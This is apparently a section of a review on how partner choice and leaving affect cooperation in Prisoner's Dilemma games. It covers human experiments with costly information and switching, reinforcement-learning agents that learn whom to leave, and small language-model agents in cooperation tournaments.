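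Melamed and colleagues also ran a version in which links were fixed but players could choose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. Cooperation was then as high as on changing networks, according to Northwestern University's summary of the study, *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*. Some of the benefit of changing links may therefore come from the other experiments' requirement that players treat all neighbours alike. Under that rule, a player who defects against one cheat also hurts every cooperating neighbour, and can respond to the cheat alone only by cutting the link. Zhang's lasting pairs, who cooperated more than players who could leave, were also free of this restriction.

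In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) had people play a separate repeated game with each partner. Players still cooperated more when they could break links, which they did mainly with defectors.

### When information has a price

Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014), in *Know Thy Neighbor*, had students in Lausanne play a 15-round game. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate, and could then either drop one neighbour or ask for a link to a random stranger. Before accepting a link, they could pay to learn whether the other person had just cooperated. They could see for free how many of their current neighbours had defected.

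Information was free in some groups. In others it cost 4 points, about half of what a player gained from one round with a cooperator, or 8 points, nearly all of that gain:

| Price of information | Cooperators who bought it | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | About 80% |
| 4 | Just under 80% | About 55% |
| 8 | About 60% | About 35% |

Slightly under half the players cooperated at the start in all three conditions, so cooperation rose when information was free and fell somewhat at the highest price. Defectors bought almost no information once it had a price, since a link to another defector did them no harm. Antonioni and colleagues calculated that paying was still worthwhile for cooperators at the highest price, because it was less than the gain from playing with a cooperator, and the information could save them from a loss to a defector. Defectors could exploit the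 cooperators who did not pay, as in the example of costly checking in the previous section.

At the middle price, some groups ended with a large majority of cooperators and others with mostly defectors, which the average does not show. This split resembles the results of models in which the outcome depends on where a population starts, but the whole experiment had only 12 runs, so it is weak evidence for a threshold.

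Information can also be wrong. In *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022), players received noisy information about each other, but everyone saw the same signals. Outside the laboratory, people may not know what others have heard about them, which makes it harder to repair an undeserved bad reputation.

### When switching has a price

Charging people for new partners should deter defectors from moving on, but it should also discourage their victims from leaving. Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann tested the effect of such a charge in *Costs for switching partners reduce network dynamics but not cooperative behaviour*. Participants played 30 rounds, with a separate game for each partner, and did not know when the experiment would end. Mutual cooperation paid €0.25, defecting on a cooperator paid €0.40, mutual defection paid nothing, and cooperating with a defector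 lost €0.10. A new link was free in one condition and cost €0.10 or €0.50 in two others.

Cheating a cooperator gained a player €0.15. By the calculation used earlier for the cost of a fresh start, charging €0.10 to change partners is too little to deter people from cheating and moving on, and €0.50 is more than enough if partnerships are likely to last. People changed partners less often when they had to pay, but they cooperated just as much when switching was free. Free switching did not produce the widespread cheating that some models predict. Either few people tried to exploit it, or the price deterred cheats about as much as it kept their victims from leaving.

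### Leaving instead of punishing

*Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016) predicts that players will punish more often when they cannot leave a bad partner, and that leaving will be more useful when they can find a better one.

Arai and colleagues found that people punish less if they think others can easily switch partners, which supports the same conclusion. They measured this belief by having participants rate twelve statements about the people around them, such as whether those people had many chances to get to know others. The statements were about other people's options rather than the participant's own because a partner with good alternatives may respond to punishment by leaving.

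Arai and colleagues also review experiments suggesting that punishment does little to attract partners. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players could either punish a defector or stop cooperating for one round, punishment produced no more cooperation than withdrawal. In other experiments, participants watched several people play and then chose one to interact with. They were less likely to choose a punisher when they would be giving to that person, but sometimes preferred punishers when they would be receiving. Generosity is a better way to attract partners, and people give more when an observer is about to choose a partner than when partners are assigned at random.

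### Learning in an hour and evolving over generations

None of these experiments involved evolution. Players in Rand's and Antonioni's experiments did not see how much others had earned, so they could not have copied the most successful players, as happens in many of the models. They responded mainly to what their neighbours did.

Shirado and colleagues estimated how strongly. Their formulas give these chances of changing behaviour from one round to the next:

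| Share of neighbours who cooperate | A cooperator starts defecting | A defector starts cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 10% |
| Half | 40% | 29% |
| All | 5% | 59% |

If cooperators and defectors had the same mix of neighbours, these averages would reduce cooperation from 65% to about 16%, even though the calculation doesn't involve anyone comparing payoffs. Changing links can slow or stop this decline by surrounding cooperators with other cooperators. This assortment raises cooperators' payoffs in the evolutionary models, and in the laboratory it also matters because it keeps people who return like for like cooperating.

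The prospect of new partners can change this reaction. Jordan and colleagues conclude that on the faster-changing networks, people were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, presumably to attract better ones. The effect was limited, because over all rounds together, defectors with more cooperative neighbours were still more likely to switch to cooperating. Shirado and colleagues found that some people kept defecting however many links they lost.

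Unlike simulated payoff-maximisers, some people also care about how others fare. A changing network might lead even egoists to cooperate in order to attract profitable partners, or it might help only those who already care about others. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, classified participants as egoistic or prosocial beforehand and placed them in uniform or mixed networks. As the title states, a prosocial orientation changed how the networks developed and increased cooperation.

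The experiments therefore test how well partner choice maintains cooperation better than they test how cooperation begins. Between about 40% and 65% of participants cooperated at the start in the experiments of Zhang, Antonioni and Shirado, whereas the hard problem in the models is getting from almost no cooperators to the few per cent they need. A game of 12 or even 80 rounds is also too short to show whether cooperation would survive indirect invasion, which takes thousands of replacements in Graser and colleagues' simulations. An experimenter could better test how cooperation begins by placing a few cooperative players in a group that had already settled into defection, and letting them leave.

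## Do agents that learn find the same strategies?

Several researchers have studied partner choice with reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. They use these programs because they can start with no habits and play millions of rounds, whereas participants in an experiment arrive with a lifetime of habits and have little time to change them.

Most of these studies use a method called Q-learning. For each situation and each possible action, an agent keeps an estimate of the total payoff that will follow. After acting, it updates the estimate:

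new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest payoff + γ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how quickly the agent's estimates change, and γ determines how much weight future payoffs get. Without the last term, the estimate would be the running average that players kept in the model of Stanley and colleagues. The last term lets an agent learn that a move with a high payoff now can leave it in a bad position. An agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another.

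In evolutionary models, an exploited agent keeps its strategy and leaves few copies. An exploited reinforcement learner can instead change its own behaviour, and it learns without copying other agents. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider reinforcement learning closer to real social learning, because people can't directly observe or exactly copy one another's strategies. But all agents learn at the same time, so what an agent learned among defectors may be wrong once others start to cooperate.

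### Choosing partners by their last move

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let learning agents choose their partners, using the payoffs of the running example. In each round, every agent sees the last move of all the others and picks one of them. The chosen agent can't refuse, and several agents may pick the same one. Each pair then plays once, with each partner knowing the other's last move.

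An agent that responds only to this move has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and the reverse of Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat here copies the partner's last move even if the partner made it against somebody else, so it works like a reputation rule. The agents learned in several stages:

| Training episodes | What agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | Nearly all defect, because they do not yet know how to choose partners |
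| 2,500 to 5,000 | They pick agents who have just cooperated and defect against them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | More of them play Tit-for-Tat, exploitation falls and mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome |
| From 15,000 | Most games end in mutual cooperation, and most agents play Tit-for-Tat |

With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Cooperation could be sustained if most agents played Tit-for-Tat and could see a random partner's last move. An agent that defected would gain 1, but its next partner would defect against it. To repair its record, it would have to cooperate in that round and earn 0 instead of 3. But cooperation is hard to establish among agents who defect against everyone, because a good record brings no benefit.

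When agents can choose their partners, a good record at least brings more games. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that this gives cooperators more chances to earn something, and that exploration then produces enough cooperative partners to reward them. It probably helps that no payoff in this game is negative. A cooperator earns 0 from each defector who picks it, so being picked often can't reduce its total. Without the extra 1 in its payoff, it would lose 1 each time, and it could not refuse to play.

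A Tit-for-Tat agent that defects against a defector is less likely to be chosen in the next round because, as in Roberts's model of reputation, retaliation damages its own record. Unconditional cooperators avoid this loss and at one stage earned the most, although they depended on Tit-for-Tat agents to keep defectors in check.

Exploration had much the same two effects as mutation did in the 2014 simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues. Agents that explored more went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. Those that explored too little never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes.

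### Leaving instead of choosing

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, replaced free choice of partners with the option to leave. Their 20 agents played 20 rounds per episode, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, each agent decided whether to stay with its partner, and the program randomly paired those without partners.

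Some earlier studies required every player to leave after a defection, a rule called out-for-tat. Leung and Turrini wanted to know whether agents would learn such a rule by themselves. Their agents could learn any of four rules for staying or leaving: always stay, always leave, out-for-tat, or leave after cooperation. Each agent combined one of these rules with one of the four strategies for playing, which makes 16 possible combinations.

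The agents again began by learning to defect. Between episodes 500 and 3,000, many learned to stay with a partner, or at least with a cooperative one. Cooperation grew only after these rules had become common, and it overtook mutual defection at around episode 20,000. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and this share levelled off at about 85% when the simulations ran for twice as long. Nearly half the agents then combined out-for-tat with either Tit-for-Tat or unconditional cooperation. Out-for-tat with unconditional cooperation is the leave-if-cheated strategy.

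According to Leung and Turrini, out-for-tat is much easier to learn than Tit-for-Tat, because staying with a cooperator is good for any agent and leaving a defector does no harm. Once agents leave defectors, cooperators can find one another and stay together, which makes cooperation worth learning. When every agent had to use out-for-tat, cooperation rose sooner but ended at a similar level, above 80%. When agents were matched at random and could not choose to keep or leave a partner, defection took over.

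Unlike the players in the 2014 model, these agents could see a new partner's last move, so a defector who left took its bad record along. Among Tit-for-Tat agents, the defector would earn 5 once and then meet a partner who defected. If it alternated between defecting and cooperating to repair its record, it would average 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

The result may also depend on how agents explore. These agents explored less when one action had a clearly higher estimate than the other, which helped stable pairs last. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperation may not survive if agents keep exploring at a constant rate. Population size seems to matter less, since results were practically the same with 40 and 60 agents.

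### When new partners are strangers

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed the information about new partners, so agents made their first move knowing nothing about the other player. Agents could instead behave differently depending on how long the pair had been together. In the main version, each agent learned one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds. From the second round on, it could respond to the partner's last move, and it could leave after any round.

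Separate policies for new and established partners allow a trust-building phase. In the running example, one opening round of defection can deter cheating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's condition implies that one round is never enough, and that two are enough only if q is at least 0.62.

Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, derive a similar condition for very patient players who all follow the same planned sequence of moves. Anyone whose partner departs from the plan starts again with somebody new. A plan is stable if, at every step, a player would lose more by repeating the earlier steps than it could gain by cheating:

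| Payoffs | Opening rounds of defection | Gain from cheating | Loss from starting again | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The tie in the second row counts against cooperation because the cheat's gain comes before the loss. Leaving is the strongest punishment available in this model, since a player who faced anything worse would leave.

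Berker and Conitzer call the opening phase "hazing" and show that it can include some cooperation. In one of their games, mutual defection gives each player 4, moderate cooperation 5 and full cooperation 8, while a player who cheats a full cooperator gets 14. After one opening round of defection, a serial cheat averages (4 + 14)/2 = 9, more than the 8 from full cooperation. If the partners also spend a round at moderate cooperation, the cheat's average falls to (4 + 5 + 14)/3, or about 7.7. In games with many possible actions, finding the least wasteful opening is computationally hard in general, although Berker and Conitzer's algorithms did so efficiently in practice.

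Russell, Leung and Turrini's learners played with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first round with a partner was the only one they could learn to treat differently, so according to the theory, they have no stable cooperative plan. Yet cooperation reached 75% at around episode five million and stayed there. Within 100 episodes, almost all had learned to defect against a new partner. Over the next million episodes, they learned to leave defectors in later rounds and then to cooperate in those rounds, either unconditionally or as Tit-for-Tat players.

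Russell and colleagues explain that leaving a partner has worse consequences in a varied population than in the theory, where everyone follows the same plan. A calculation supports this. Suppose a cheat defects in the first two rounds with each partner and then moves on, and that a fraction a of new partners cooperate in the second round. The cheat averages 1 + 2a per round. If a is 1, this equals the 3 that an established pair of cooperators earns. If a quarter of new partners keep defecting, the average falls to 2.5. The remaining defectors therefore help to deter cheating, as the myopic players do in Ghosh and Ray's model.

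Nearly 70% of the agents learned one of two ways to treat a new partner. These agents all defect in the first round, but some then always stay, while others stay only if the partner also defected. The second group opens the same way as a trust-building player. According to Russell and colleagues, this opening lets an agent exploit a cooperator and then look for another, and it means that any partnership that lasts starts on equal terms. The resemblance is weaker in later rounds, when a trust-building player always leaves a partner who cheats, but some of these agents stay and retaliate.

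About a quarter of the agents still changed partners in each round. New partners nearly always defect in their first round together, which could account for most of the missing 25% of cooperation.

When agents could learn separate policies for the first round, the second round and all later ones, most defected in both of the first two rounds and cooperated afterwards. Two rounds is the shortest initial period of defection that the theory allows with these payoffs. But cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. Russell and colleagues suggest that the larger number of strategies made it harder for agents to tell which ones would work well in the long run. The extra round of defection must also have lowered the figure directly.

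When strangers know nothing about each other, agents that learn and the evolved automata of Graser and colleagues thus both develop delayed cooperation. Learners take longer to develop it than to learn to use records. Russell, Leung and Turrini's agents needed about 50 times as many episodes to reach 75% as Leung and Turrini's agents, which had records, needed to reach nearly 80%, although the learning rules also differed slightly.

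### When learners never start to cooperate

Ueshima and colleagues found that the power to cut a link is not always enough to produce cooperation. In their simulations, two agents played a donation game in which the benefit was twice the cost. If either agent cut their link, both earned 0, the same as for mutual defection. Each simulation ran for 200,000 episodes of ten rounds.

| One of the two agents | No link changes | Changes every second round | Changes every round |
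|---|---|---|---|
| Learns how to play, like the other | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation recovers after a dip |
| Plays Tit-for-Tat | Cooperation emerges | Cooperation emerges | Cooperation emerges |

Even the agents with a fixed way of playing learned when to cut the link, so an unconditional cooperator could protect itself by leaving a defector if it could do so often enough. Forcing one agent to link with a cooperator and cut off a defector was not enough to produce cooperation. The agents began to cooperate first and then learned to cut off defectors, which strengthened cooperation.

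In Leung and Turrini's simulations, agents instead learned whom to leave before they learned to cooperate. The number of agents may explain the difference. With only two, an agent that cuts its link has no better partner to go to, whereas in a group of 20 a few early cooperators can find each other. The studies also used different learning programs, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Language models that can leave

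In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) let language models end a Prisoner's Dilemma match after any round and move on to the next opponent. Each tournament had six players, all running the same model, and the instructions gave payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 without using the words "cooperate" or "defect". Each player had too few rounds in total to play every match to its full length. When the goal was the highest personal score, Qwen3 cooperated 22% of the time, Phi4 21% and Cogito 50%. When players belonged to competing teams but also met their own teammates, the figures were 32%, 43% and 55%. Players could leave matches in every version, so the experiment does not show how that option affected cooperation.

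Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, studied eight agents in a network over 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. Between rounds, agents could drop a randomly drawn neighbour or add a randomly drawn stranger. In groups that ran a single model, Mistral always cooperated, Llama3 did so 86% to 100% of the time, Gemma3 19% to 76% and Phi3 32% to 43%, depending on the initial network. Cooperation also varied with the instructions, from 65% when they were neutral to 89% when agents were told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's. This study had no fixed network for comparison either. Both studies used small models, and newer ones may behave differently. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas.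 It compares four ways to make them cooperate, but does not include partner choice.
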